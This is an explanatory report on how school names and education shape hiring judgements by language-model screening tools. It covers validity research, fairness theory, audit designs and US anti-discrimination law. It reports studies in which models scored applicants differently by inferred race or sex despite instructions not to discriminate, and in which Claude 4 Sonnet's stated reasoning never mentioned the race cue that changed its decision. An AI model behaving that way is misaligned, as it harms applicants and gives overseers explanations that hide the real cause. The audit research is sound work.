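Psychologists measure how well a hiring method works by its validity, the correlation between applicants' results on it and their later job performance. For years the standard figures came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argued that many of those figures were too high.

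| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Work experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Years of education | 0.10 | not re-estimated |

Much of the dispute is about range restriction. If a company hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores are similar, and the correlation between scores and performance is weaker among them than it would be among all applicants. Researchers adjust for this by raising the observed correlation. For cognitive ability, they raised it from 0.28 to 0.36 to allow for errors in supervisors' ratings, then to 0.51 to correct for range restriction. Sackett and colleagues object to the last step because most employees in these studies had not been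 hired on the basis of the test, so their scores were not much restricted. Some psychologists think this revision removes too much of the correction, but Sackett and colleagues calculate that even a generous correction would add only 0.02 on average to their estimates.

The figure for work experience is lower for another reason: the old estimate measured time in the current job, while the new one measures experience before hiring, which is what a resume shows. The new estimate comes from *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019), which cautions employers against selecting people on the usual measures of experience.

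Sackett and colleagues had too little information to revise the correlation of 0.10 between amount of education and job performance, so the figure is old and poorly documented. It also doesn't cover the field of study or the school. A correlation of 0.10 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in performance between two equally large groups.

Grades predict job performance better. *Making the grade?* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) combined 114 estimates and found an average correlation of 0.21 between academic and job performance. The correlations were in the 0.30s and 0.40s for courses specific to the major or close to the work. Academic performance also predicted better when all the applicants came from the same university or the same major, probably because the same grade means different things across universities and majors. A school's name could therefore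 help an employer interpret a grade, which is one legitimate use for it.

There is less direct evidence on prestige. In an NZ Herald article, the researchers describe their study of 28,339 students from 294 universities, who spent two months in international teams on consulting projects for real clients. Performance rose by 1.9% for every 1,000 places higher a student's university stood in a world ranking, so students from universities 200 places apart would differ by less than 0.4%. The researchers controlled only for age, gender and year of study. Students from higher-ranked universities also did better on cognitive tests and wrote better, both of which an employer could check directly, but they tended to pay less attention to relationships within the team.

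In *College Quality and Employee Job Performance*, Bowman and Mehay (2002) studied US Navy officers. Among those in administrative and support roles, graduates of private colleges received better appraisals than other officers, whatever the quality of the college. This suggests that whether a college is private can matter separately from how selective it is.

The benchmark depends on incremental validity, which is how much a signal improves the prediction of job performance once the rest of the resume is known. If two predictors are uncorrelated, their combined validity is

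√(v₁² + v₂²).

Adding years of education to a cognitive ability test raises validity from 0.51 to 0.52 with the 1998 figures, and from 0.31 to 0.33 with the revised figure. Adding education to work experience raises validity from 0.07 to 0.12. Education therefore adds the most when the employer knows little else. Any overlap between the predictors would reduce these gains. None of this research measures what a school's name adds to a complete resume, which is what an auditor most needs to know.

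The validity figures also suggest that an r of 0.75 is much too high for a typical resume. In the benchmark, r is the square of the correlation between the evidence and what the employer wants to predict, so 0.75 implies a correlation of 0.87. Even a structured interview, with a validity of 0.42, has an r of only about 0.18 as a predictor of performance. Group averages count for more when the evidence about individuals is weak. With an r of 0.18, and provided that the employer has the averages right, school averages 0.2 standard deviations apart would justify a gap of 0.16, and averages 0.4 apart would justify a gap of 0.33.

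### Wrong averages, biased outcomes and missing data

The formula should use the average for the people from each school who apply for this job. Columbia graduates who apply to be junior analysts at an insurer may be quite different from Columbia graduates in general. A language model's information about the school probably comes mostly from text about its successful alumni, so there is little reason to trust its implicit average.

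Aigner and Cain assume that employers estimate group averages correctly, because an employer who overrated one group would lose out to competitors who didn't. They acknowledge that this argument fails if every employer makes the same mistake. A shared mistake is easier to imagine when many employers use the same model.

Resumes may also predict ability less reliably for graduates of some schools than for others. Aigner and Cain mention that the SAT, a US college admissions test, predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for White ones. Suppose r were 0.75 for graduates of one school and 0.5 for graduates of another with the same average. Two applicants with resumes one standard deviation above that average would then have expected abilities 0.75 and 0.50 standard deviations above it. Strong applicants from the second school would be rated lower than equally strong applicants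 from the first, and weak applicants would be rated higher, even though the schools' graduates are equally good on average.

The measure of success may itself depend on prestige, which is a more basic problem. Fortune (2023) reports that among students with similar grades, test scores and other credentials, those from the Ivy League and a few comparable universities were 17.6 percentage points more likely than state-school students to be hired by an elite firm. If an auditor counted a job at such a firm as success, the school would predict success, but perhaps only because those firms prefer its graduates. Pay has the same weakness. According to the NZ Herald article, early-career salaries are 47% higher for graduates of the top ten US colleges than for graduates of the City University of New York system. Supervisors' ratings are better, but knowing where someone studied may influence them.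 Error rates, sales or work graded by people who don't know the author's school would be safer.

Employers also see job performance only for the people they hire. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two schools, and 50 from the first and 30 from the second would do well. The employer trusts the first school and hires 40 of its graduates, of whom 28 (70%) do well. It hires only the ten most impressive applicants from the second, of whom eight (80%) do well.

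| | First school | Second school |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would do well | 50% | 30% |
| Hires who do well | 70% | 80% |

The employer's records now make the second school look better, although its applicants were weaker on average. With other hiring rules, the records could exaggerate or hide the first school's advantage. Castleman and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. Spence describes an extreme version, in which people with certain characteristics stop applying because they expect to be turned down. The employer then gets no evidence about them, and a mistaken belief can last indefinitely.

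An employer could get better data by hiding the school's name for a random share of vacancies, hiring on the remaining evidence and tracking the performance of everyone hired. If r is 0.75 and supervisors' ratings have a reliability of 0.60 (the figure Sackett and colleagues use), the employer would need about 1,400 hires from each group of schools to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations. Only very large employers, or vendors that can pool data from many clients, could run that test. Few vendors seem to do even basic checks. Castleman and colleagues cite a review of 18 companies that sold algorithmic pre-employment assessments, which found that only one had published validation studies of its models.

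### Tests that don't need performance data

Castleman and colleagues avoid the missing data by building pairs of resumes in which the right answer is known. A model extracts the required and preferred qualifications from a real job description and writes a resume that meets exactly the required ones. Removing one to three required qualifications makes a weaker candidate, and adding one to three preferred ones makes a stronger one.

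They then measure two kinds of validity. Criterion validity is the share of pairs with unequal qualifications in which the model picks the better-qualified candidate. Discriminant validity is the share of equally qualified pairs in which it picks neither, even though the resumes differ in wording and demographic cues such as names.

When candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one 87% to 93% of the time, depending on which model had written the resumes. GPT-5 did so 83% to 90% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B only 44% to 50%. When candidates differed by three qualifications, Claude and GPT-5 picked the better one at least 98% of the time, and Llama 76% to 88%. Most errors were failures to choose either candidate, and for the median model only 7% were choices of the weaker one. On real resumes for software jobs, taken from Reddit, criterion validity was 0.09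 lower on average. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger, newer ones did best, so current models may well do better.

The method measures whether a model follows the job description, not whether the listed qualifications predict performance. If an employer asks for a bachelor's degree that the job doesn't need, a model scores well by preferring applicants who have one.

One example from Castleman and colleagues shows how carefully an auditor has to build such tests for education. The stronger resume listed a computer science degree from Harvard, and the weaker one listed no education. Seven of eight models declined to choose between them, which the researchers count as an error. But the job description asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience", so declining to choose was arguably correct if the second applicant had that experience. Because the degree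 was from Harvard, a preference for the first resume could also have reflected the school's prestige as well as the degree itself.

An auditor can adapt the method by adding, removing or swapping one education entry at a time, using ordinary schools except when testing prestige, and stating clearly whether the applicant has equivalent experience. The auditor should also use versions of the job description that do and don't require the qualification.

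### Four cases

| Change to the resume | The job | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a nursing licence | The law requires the licence | Rejection |
| Replace an economics degree with a history degree from the same school | Financial analysis | A lower score, with a smaller drop if the resume proves the same skills in other ways |
| Add a bachelor's degree | No duty uses it | No change, unless performance data support one |
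| Swap one school for another with the same accredited programme | The job needs that programme | No change, or at most a small gap supported by data |

A legally required licence is the simplest case because it hardly depends on prediction. A hospital can't employ an unlicensed applicant as a nurse however capable she is, so a tool should reject her for that job. Once both applicants have the licence, the school should matter less, as Deming and colleagues suggested, but passing the licensing exam shows only that someone reached the minimum. How well such exams predict performance is also uncertain. *What Do We Know About Job Knowledge Tests?* (2025) describes its evidence on professional certification tests as some of the first to combine results across studies. To build the test, the auditor should remove the licence and leave the nursing degree, because a resume with the licence but no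 degree could describe someone who can't exist.

Some preference for a relevant degree, such as Dana's in economics, is reasonable because the high correlations for job-related coursework suggest that a degree's content matters. The preference should shrink if the applicant with the history degree has passed a financial modelling test or spent two years building forecasts. An auditor can check this by pairing each degree with weak and then strong evidence of skill. If the gap between the two degrees is as large with strong evidence as with weak, the model is probably treating the economics degree as valuable in itself.

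A preference for a degree is harder to judge when the job doesn't require one. Suppose an applicant for a job as a warehouse picker has a bachelor's in history. By the standard of Castleman and colleagues, any preference for her is an error, because the job description doesn't list a degree. Under signalling theory, the degree might still indicate persistence, and the benchmark would then allow a small advantage. But the best available correlation between years of education and job performance is only 0.10, and she might leave sooner for a better job. Giving her no advantage is a sensible default until the employer has evidence of its own. The models Chupilkin tested might well favour her anyway, since they rated graduates higher even as tenants.

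Two schools with the same accredited programme differ mainly in the students they admit. Accreditation sets a common minimum for what a programme teaches, which weakens the human capital argument for preferring either school. If one school's students are stronger by 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the rest of the resume has a reliability of 0.75, the benchmark allows a gap of 0.05. It allows a larger gap if the rest of the resume is less reliable. Either gap is justified only if the employer knows the averages for these two programmes. A university's prestige is a poor substitute, because an ordinary university can have an excellent engineering department. Without data on the programmes themselves, a tool should treat the two graduates alike.

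### Whether accurate prediction is enough

Even if the insurer had excellent data and its tool gave Columbia graduates exactly the advantage the benchmark allows, some people would object. Economists were already arguing about this in the 1970s.

Aigner and Cain side with the employer. They define discrimination against a group as pay that isn't proportional to the group's average productivity, and an employer who predicts without bias doesn't do that. Any imperfect prediction underrates some individuals and overrates others. If a firm pays all college graduates a wage equal to their average productivity, the most productive graduates are underpaid and the least productive are overpaid, but graduates as a group are paid what they produce. An employer who ignored the school would also make mistakes, sometimes passing over the applicant who was more likely to do well.

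The trouble with this defence is that the errors do not fall equally on everyone. By Aigner and Cain's own formula, the average prediction for people of the same true ability is

r × true ability + (1 − r) × school average.

If r is 0.75 and the two schools' averages differ by 0.4, a graduate of the lower-average school can expect a prediction 0.1 below that of an equally able graduate of the other school, because of how other graduates of her school perform. A cut-off that admits 10% of graduates from the higher-average school would admit only about 8% of graduates with equally strong resumes from hers.

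Others hold that employers owe each applicant an individual assessment. Aigner and Cain quote Francine Blau and Carol Jusenius, who argued that treating people as if they had their group's average characteristics is discrimination even if the employer is right about the average. Lester Thurow similarly defined statistical discrimination as judging people by their group's average instead of their own characteristics. An applicant can improve her own work but not her classmates', and her choice of college at 18 may have depended on what her family could afford.

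Aigner and Cain reply by asking what counts as a person's own characteristic. A test score also puts someone in a group, the people with that score, and it is useful only because of how that group performs on average. The same is true of Dana's two years in claims. If employers could not generalise from groups at all, they could not use resumes.

This reply is a good argument against banning all generalisation, but it doesn't make every generalisation equally fair. A work sample depends on what Dana can do now, while her school's average depends mostly on other people. Employers can also rely less on the school by gathering better evidence. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Why college reputation matters so much to students and employers* recommends college exit exams partly because they would let students from less famous colleges show what they know. If better evidence raised r from 0.5 to 0.9,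 the gap justified by averages 0.4 apart would fall from 0.20 to 0.04, and the two sides would have much less to disagree about.

An employer who can cheaply give every applicant a short job knowledge test has a weak justification for relying on the school's name, even if the name predicts performance. Where better evidence is expensive or slow to collect, the employer has to choose between slightly more accurate hiring and fairer treatment of able people from less prestigious schools. Employers can use performance data to measure how much accuracy is at stake, but not to decide whether accuracy or fairness should come first.

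## When the school stands in for race, sex or class, and what the law asks

US law limits employers' freedom to trade fairness for accuracy. A school's name can reveal an applicant's race or sex, and the law restricts how employers may use such information even when it comes from a feature that looks neutral.

### What a school's name reveals

A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected trait. Someone with a bachelor's degree from a women's college such as Smith is almost certainly a woman. About three-quarters of students at historically Black colleges and universities are Black, so a degree from one of them, such as Howard, is strong evidence that an applicant is Black.

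Most other schools reveal less about an applicant's race or sex but may reveal social class. In *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (2023), the economists Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman compared children with similar admission test scores. Those from the richest 1% of families were more than twice as likely as middle-class children to attend an Ivy League college or one of a few similarly selective private universities.

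The best-known hiring tool to use schools this way is one that Amazon abandoned. Reuters reported in 2018, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that a team at the company had started work in 2014 on software that gave applicants one to five stars. The team trained it on ten years of resumes, most of them from men. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the software rated women unfairly for technical jobs. It marked down resumes containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which Reuters' sources did not name.

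Amazon's engineers made the software neutral to those terms but could not be sure it would not respond to other terms in the same way. The company later disbanded the team. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but the sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations without relying on them alone.

The tool was not a language model, and it learned from one company's applicants. Language models train on much broader text, so the case is poor evidence that current models penalise women's colleges. It does show that a tool can learn a proxy that nobody specified.

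### Crossing the school with the applicant's name

Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, but they differ in prestige and in what they suggest about an applicant's race. An auditor can help separate the effects of prestige and race by also varying the applicant's name, because the school adds less information about race when the name already signals it.

In this invented example, a model scores four versions of one resume on a scale of 1 to 10. In separate sessions, it estimates how likely each applicant is to be Black.

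| Applicant's name | Georgetown: score | Georgetown: chance of being Black | Howard: score | Howard: chance of being Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-coded | 7.00 | 0% | 6.90 | 50% |
| Black-coded | 7.36 | 90% | 7.10 | 100% |

Suppose that each score follows the formula

score = base + q × Howard + r × chance of being Black.

The variable "Howard" is 1 for a Howard degree and 0 for a Georgetown degree. The term r is the effect of inferred race, and q is the effect of everything else about the school, including prestige.

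1. With a White-coded name, Howard changes the score by −0.10. It also raises the chance of being Black by 0.5, so q + 0.5r = −0.10.
2. With a Black-coded name, Howard changes the score by −0.26 and raises the chance by 0.1, so q + 0.1r = −0.26.
3. Subtracting gives 0.4r = 0.16, so r is 0.40 and q is −0.30.

This model gives higher scores to applicants it infers are Black and, for other reasons, to applicants from Georgetown. An auditor who tested only White-coded names would have found a gap of 0.10 and missed both effects. The table has four scores and the formula has only three unknowns, so the auditor can use the extra score to check the formula. Changing the name should raise the score by 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36 at Georgetown and by 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 at Howard, as it does here.

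The formula assumes that race has the same effect whether the model infers it from the name or the school. That assumption may be wrong. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that models' responses to different groups signalled by the same kind of cue were more alike than their responses to one group signalled by different kinds of cue. If real scores fail the built-in check, a likely reason is that the two cues have different effects. The auditor also needs several schools of each type and many names, for the same reasons as in any school swap.

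The same table doesn't work for women's colleges, because a man's name with a bachelor's degree from Smith makes an implausible resume. An auditor can instead compare Smith with a similar coed college, once under women's names and once under initials. "Sarah Mills" already indicates a woman, so the college adds almost no information about sex. If Smith's effect is much larger with "S. Mills", the model is probably responding to the sex it infers for the applicant.

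Published audits have not fully carried out this design. Gao and colleagues gave both applicants in each pair the same school. Iso and colleagues varied names and schools but published separate coefficients for each, which do not show how the two combine.

### When an alumni network signals race

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used colleges to signal race. They took 120 real information technology resumes and dropped nine very long ones. To each anonymised resume they added a line saying that the applicant belonged to the alumni tech network of one of four universities. Howard and Morehouse, both HBCUs, signalled a Black applicant, and Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. They chose the pairs to match on city and, broadly, on academic standing.

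The models then decided whether to interview each applicant. The prompt named Meta as the employer, described its company culture, and included an instruction not to discriminate. The open-weight models that Karvonen and Marks tested still favoured applicants linked to HBCUs. In this experiment and a companion one on highly selective hiring, the gaps in interview rates reached 7.6 percentage points.

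A realistic setting seems to widen the racial gap. When Karvonen and Marks signalled race by name and gave the models little context, instructions against bias kept the gap below two points in the open-weight models. Adding the description of Meta raised it to 11 points for Mistral Small 24B, again in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference to those three. The effect of the setting may help explain why Iso and colleagues found almost no school effect in GPT-4o with a simpler prompt, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

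Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige, region and academic focus. Prestige probably doesn't explain the direction of the gap, since Georgetown and Emory reject a larger share of their applicants than Howard and Morehouse do. Morehouse is also a men's college, and the models favoured women in the other tests.

Their main evidence that the models were responding to race comes from editing the models' internal activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They first compared the average activations for Black and White people in a separate set of artificial scenarios. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, along which the model appears to represent race. They then set every resume to the midpoint, b, along that direction:

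edited activation = v − (v · u − b) × u.

Here v is the original activation and v · u is its position along the direction. If Black applicants averaged 3 and White applicants 1, they would move every resume to 2 and leave everything unrelated to that direction unchanged. They did the same for sex.

The edit shrank the gap between the two kinds of college, typically to below 2.5 points, even though the researchers had found the direction without using any colleges. That would be surprising if the models had responded only to prestige. But the direction might also capture other things that models associate with race, such as family income, so the result doesn't prove that race was the only cause.

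The experiment also used only two colleges per group, and its resumes signaled a college through membership in its alumni network, not through a degree. A resume could list one university under education and membership in another's alumni network. The study is good evidence that a college's name can trigger a racial preference, but weaker evidence of how models treat HBCU degrees in general.

Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 resumes for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when the name changed, and found no mention of race or sex in the model's reasoning.

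### Other clues left after anonymisation

An employer might respond by deleting names and schools from resumes before the model processes them. Tan and colleagues' study of anonymised resumes from Singapore suggests that languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies would still give plenty of clues to a candidate's ethnicity and sex. Its 4,000 resume versions suggested four ethnic groups and two sexes, but the study did not vary schools.

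Models identified ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and sex with scores of 0.911 to 0.980. F1 is an accuracy measure that reaches 1 when every answer is right. Several weak clues can together reveal a trait that none of them reveals alone. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from languages alone, but not sex. Adding activities raised its F1 for sex from 0.474 to 0.774, and adding volunteering and hobbies raised it to 0.980.

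Resumes with clues suggesting a Chinese man ranked highest most often, and those suggesting a Malay or Indian woman tended to rank near the bottom. Some clues might be relevant to a job. Membership of a robotics club, for example, suggests technical interest. Tan and colleagues tested four models on resumes that differed only in the languages listed, and the Chinese version still came first most often. None of the job descriptions required a language, although an employer in Singapore could have a legitimate use for Mandarin.

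A model can identify an applicant's group without treating that group differently. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) varied the community work, activities and interests on 620 resumes for professional jobs in Sydney, but kept the listed language the same. Nine open-weight models identified the intended ethnic background 75.7% of the time. All nine were right every time when the clues were explicit, but their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69% when the clues were subtle.

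Yet when the models scored the resumes from 0 to 100, any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points. When the models had to choose between two resumes, they selected minority versions at only 0.39 times the Anglo rate. This looked like severe discrimination, but it disappeared when the models could declare a tie. The ties may hide small preferences, as they can in other audits, but the scores also differed little between the versions.

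### PopResume's two routes

Matched resumes show the effect of changing one clue, but not how much each part of a resume contributes to the gap between men and women or between racial groups. Yu and colleagues built the *PopResume* dataset from US population data to measure those contributions.

It contains 60,884 invented resumes for five jobs. The researchers drew each applicant's age, sex, race, state and education level from census survey records, and used other data to assign a plausible name and years of experience. They then assigned education level and experience to a qualifications route, which they call business necessity, and name and state to a proxy route, which they call redlining, after the practice of refusing services to minority neighbourhoods.

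For sex, the method works as follows.

1. The total effect is the average score if everyone were a man minus the average score if everyone were a woman, with resume details changing as they typically would.
2. The direct effect is the part that remains if only the applicant's sex changes and the resume details stay as they would be for a woman.
3. The indirect effect is the total minus the direct effect. It comes from the resume details.
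4. The indirect effect is then split between the two routes.

Let S(m, w) be a man's expected score with the qualifications typical of a man and the proxies typical of a woman, and define the other combinations in the same way. The two routes are

qualifications = ½[S(m, m) − S(w, m)] + ½[S(m, w) − S(w, w)]

proxies = ½[S(m, m) − S(m, w)] + ½[S(w, m) − S(w, w)].

Each formula averages two calculations because the effect of changing qualifications may depend on whether the proxies have already changed. The effect through qualifications and the effect through proxies add up to the indirect effect.

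The table gives some results for text resumes scored from 0 to 100. Positive numbers favour men in the first four rows and White applicants in the last. The three parts add up to the total, apart from rounding.

| Job and model | Total | Direct | Qualifications | Proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.66 | 0.47 | 2.71 | −2.53 |
| Software developers, GPT-4o-mini | −0.03 | −0.88 | 1.63 | −0.78 |
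| Accountants, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 3.37 | 2.02 | −3.05 |
| Teachers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Construction labourers (race), GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.29 | −0.01 |

The second row shows how a small overall gap can mislead. GPT-4o-mini scored men and women almost equally as software developers, but by this method's estimates, several sizeable effects cancelled out. Yu and colleagues analysed 120 combinations of job, model, resume format and protected trait. Both routes had statistically significant effects in 53 of them. In six others, the qualifications route had a significant effect, but the proxy route and the direct effect were not significant. In another six, only the proxy route had a significant effect.

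The direct effects are hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations without a resume photo, and they conclude that models inferred sex or race from other details. But by the rules they describe, a text resume signals sex only through the details assigned to the two routes. With those details held constant, nothing in the text could produce a direct effect of sex.

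The likely source is how the analysis groups those details. It sorts first names into male, female and neutral, and puts associate and bachelor's degrees in one category, although the model saw the exact name and degree. Some of the effect of names and degrees may therefore be counted as direct. The method also has to estimate scores for men with typically female names, and the data include few such men. When resumes included photos, a direct effect was more plausible, and in 8 of 20 comparisons the photo noticeably increased it.

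### Counting education as legitimate in advance

The more important problem for an education audit is that Yu and colleagues put education level on the legitimate route before they look at any results. Their method therefore can't settle whether a model gives a degree too much weight, which is the point in dispute.

Suppose a model adds 5 points for a bachelor's degree, which 60% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants hold. The degree then creates an average gap of 5 × 0.2 = 1 point between the two groups. If performance data justified only 2 points for the degree, only 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points of that gap would be warranted. *PopResume* would count the full 1-point gap as business necessity, and would count more if the model gave the degree more weight.

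For construction labourers, the qualifications route favoured White applicants in all four language models that scored text resumes, by 0.12 to 0.51 points. For GPT-4o-mini, neither the proxy route nor the direct effect was significant, so Yu and colleagues class the gap as driven by legitimate qualifications. The route combines education with experience, so the figures don't show how much of its effect comes from schooling. But if some of it does, the model is scoring applicants higher for education in a job that rarely needs a degree.

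Yu and colleagues say their sorting is only one plausible choice, and that which routes are fair depends on law and context. Their method would let an auditor move education to the other route, but that would also be too crude, because it would treat even a nursing degree as a proxy. A better approach is to use job performance data to split the effect of education into warranted and excess parts.

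*PopResume* also gives its applicants fictional schools, so it can't show whether a model responds to real names such as Howard or Columbia. Adding real schools would be difficult because the method has to assign each detail to a single route, and one school's name can carry information about training, prestige, race and class.

### Griggs and the diploma requirement

In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It does not mention education or social class, so an insurer does not break this law merely by preferring Columbia graduates. The preference becomes a legal problem if it is linked to a protected trait.

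That can happen in two ways. The first, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of the trait itself, such as by rejecting Howard graduates because they are probably Black. Favouring them for the same reason is also a problem, because the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that Title VII protects members of majority groups by the same standard as members of minority groups. The HBCU preference that Karvonen and Marks found could therefore expose an employer to a claim, although it may be difficult to prove that the employer intended what its software did.

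Disparate impact does not require intent to discriminate. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which concerned an education requirement. Until 1965, Duke Power's plant in Draper, North Carolina, openly restricted Black employees to its labour department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job elsewhere in the plant. When the company ended that policy, it required a high-school diploma to transfer out of the department and introduced two aptitude tests.

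In the 1960 census, 34% of White men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees without diplomas, hired before the company began requiring one, were still doing satisfactory work and earning promotions. The company had not studied whether the diploma predicted performance.

The Court ruled against the company without finding that it had adopted the requirement in order to discriminate. It held that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that a requirement must have a "manifest relationship" to the job. *PopResume* would have placed a diploma on the legitimate route because it is a qualification in the ordinary sense, but the Court asked the employer for evidence that the requirement was related to the job.

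### The steps of a disparate-impact claim

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A claim has three steps.

1. The applicants identify a particular employment practice and show that it causes a disparity by race, sex or another protected trait. If they show that the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, they may challenge the process as a whole.
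2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicants can win by showing that an alternative with less impact was available and that the employer refused to adopt it.

A matched-resume audit can help with the first step by showing that the school affects the tool's decisions, but it can't show by itself that the effect harms a protected group. If an auditor reruns the tool on the real applicants with the schools removed and the racial gap shrinks, that is much better evidence that the school contributed to the gap.

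The same rerun could support the third step if the tool predicts performance just as well without school names. An employer would need the evidence on job performance at the second step, but few employers or vendors seem to have it for school names.

Investigators often begin with the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978:

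impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate.

A ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. If the Duke Power diploma requirement had applied to all men in North Carolina, the ratio would have been 12 / 34 = 0.35.

School preferences are usually harder to detect because applicants from different groups attend some of the same schools. Suppose 30% of White applicants and 15% of Black applicants went to selective schools, and the groups are otherwise alike.

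| Pass rate, selective schools | Pass rate, other schools | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 36% | 33% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 10% | 22% | 16% | 0.73 |

In the first row, the tool strongly prefers selective schools, but the ratio is well above 0.8. Only the extreme preference in the second row pushes the ratio below 0.8. A tool can therefore comply with the four-fifths rule and still give a school's name far too much weight.

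A tool that passes the rule can still have an adverse impact, because under the guidelines smaller differences may count if they are significant both statistically and in practice. With 10,000 applicants in each group, chance would almost never produce the three-point gap in the first row.

### The change in federal enforcement

The statute has not changed since 2025, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing its disparate-impact provision. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest possible priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, then moved to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. The EEOC lacked a quorum for much of 2025. According to Today's General Counsel's *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly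 Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority*, the appointment of a second Republican commissioner restored it and made it easier for the agency to reverse earlier rules.

The EEOC's plan includes rescinding the Uniform Guidelines. Seyfarth, a law firm, reports that the agency gave little reason except that they predate the 1991 Act. In July, National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) described the plan as a statement of intent, not a change in the law. By October, the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Other agencies have moved in the same direction. In August, the Federal Trade Commission said it would no longer bring discrimination cases based on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

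If the guidelines are withdrawn, the four-fifths rule will lose its main federal source, and employers will lose the government's standard guidance on validating a hiring test. *Griggs* and the 1991 Act will still bind the courts. Applicants can still go to court after filing a charge with the EEOC and receiving permission to sue, but they have to pay for the statistical evidence themselves or find a lawyer who will.

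State law may matter more as a result. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. The law also prohibits using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, but it doesn't name schools as a proxy.

### What New York City measures

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use many automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. Employers must also tell applicants in the city about the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess, at least ten business days before using it.

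The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and the two combined. For tools that give scores, the auditor bases the ratios on the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The law sets no passing mark and does not require an employer to stop using a tool because its ratio is low.

The audit doesn't compare applicants by degree, school or age, or examine what caused a gap. If a tool penalised HBCU graduates, the audit would detect this only if it noticeably lowered the ratio for Black applicants as a whole. A tool that favoured a private college's graduates over equally able graduates of a public one could still produce perfect ratios.

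Measuring at the median can also make a gap look smaller than it is in practice. Suppose two equally large groups have average scores 0.3 points apart, with the standard deviation of 1.3 used in the earlier shortlist example. About 54.6% of one group and 45.4% of the other score above the overall median, a ratio of 0.83, and the published audit would show only this ratio. If the employer instead interviews candidates above a cutoff that only 10% of the higher-scoring group reaches, the ratio falls to 0.65.

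The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and the city's rules define this narrowly. A tool is not covered if its score is one factor among several and does not outweigh the others. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score alongside everything else may conclude it needs no audit.

### Two lawsuits that mention schools

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. He is Black, is over 40, and has anxiety and depression, and he claims discrimination on all three grounds. In his complaint, he states that he has a finance degree from Morehouse, which he identifies as a historically Black college, and an associate degree from ITT Technical Institute, a for-profit college that has since closed. Morehouse is part of his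 account of how software could identify him as Black, but he does not claim that the law protects people by school.

In July 2024, the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminated. The age claim, which has advanced furthest as a group case, does not depend on race or attendance at Morehouse.

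The plaintiff in *Harper v. Sirius XM Radio* makes the proxy argument more directly. Arshon Harper, a Black IT worker in Michigan, sued the broadcaster in August 2025 after it rejected nearly all of his roughly 150 applications. He alleges that its screening software, supplied by iCIMS, used details such as schools, past employers and zip codes that disadvantaged Black applicants. He claims both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and seeks to represent other Black applicants.

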